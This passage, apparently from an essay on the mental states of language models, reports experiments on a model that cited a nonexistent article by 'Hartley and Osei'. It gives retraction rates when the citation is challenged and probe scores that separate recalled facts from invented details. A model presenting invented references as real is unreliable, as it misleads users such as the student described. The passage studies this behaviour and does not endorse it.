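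In the contrary-source test, the researcher returns to the student's original conversation, in which the model has already cited the article, and continues it in several ways, 100 times each. When the student only asks "Are you sure?", the model withdraws the reference 55 times. When the student pastes in the contents page of the cited volume, it withdraws the reference 95 times, and when the page comes from a different volume, 58 times. So the model is responding to what the page shows, not just to being challenged. In 92 of the 95 cases, it also leaves the article out of a bibliography it compiles ten messages later. A religious credence should have resisted the evidence more, so that version of the elaboration view is now hard to defend. A guess fits the results well. A mistaken belief would also fit, but the earlier tests made one unlikely. Fiction remains possible, because a storyteller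 may stop when the audience starts checking facts. It also remains possible that the model has no attitude at all, since the page makes a retraction the more probable continuation.

Finally, the researcher trains a probe to distinguish recalled facts from details in requested stories, using examples matched for confidence and genre. On a scale from 0 for recall to 1 for fiction, recalled facts average 0.15, story details 0.85 and guessed birthdays 0.30. The names "Hartley and Osei" score 0.35 and the page numbers 0.60. The names now seem more likely to be guesses than fiction, unless the probe is responding to the assistant's role. The page numbers could still be either. Someone who thinks the model has no attitudes can accept all these results and say the probe has found two ways of producing text.
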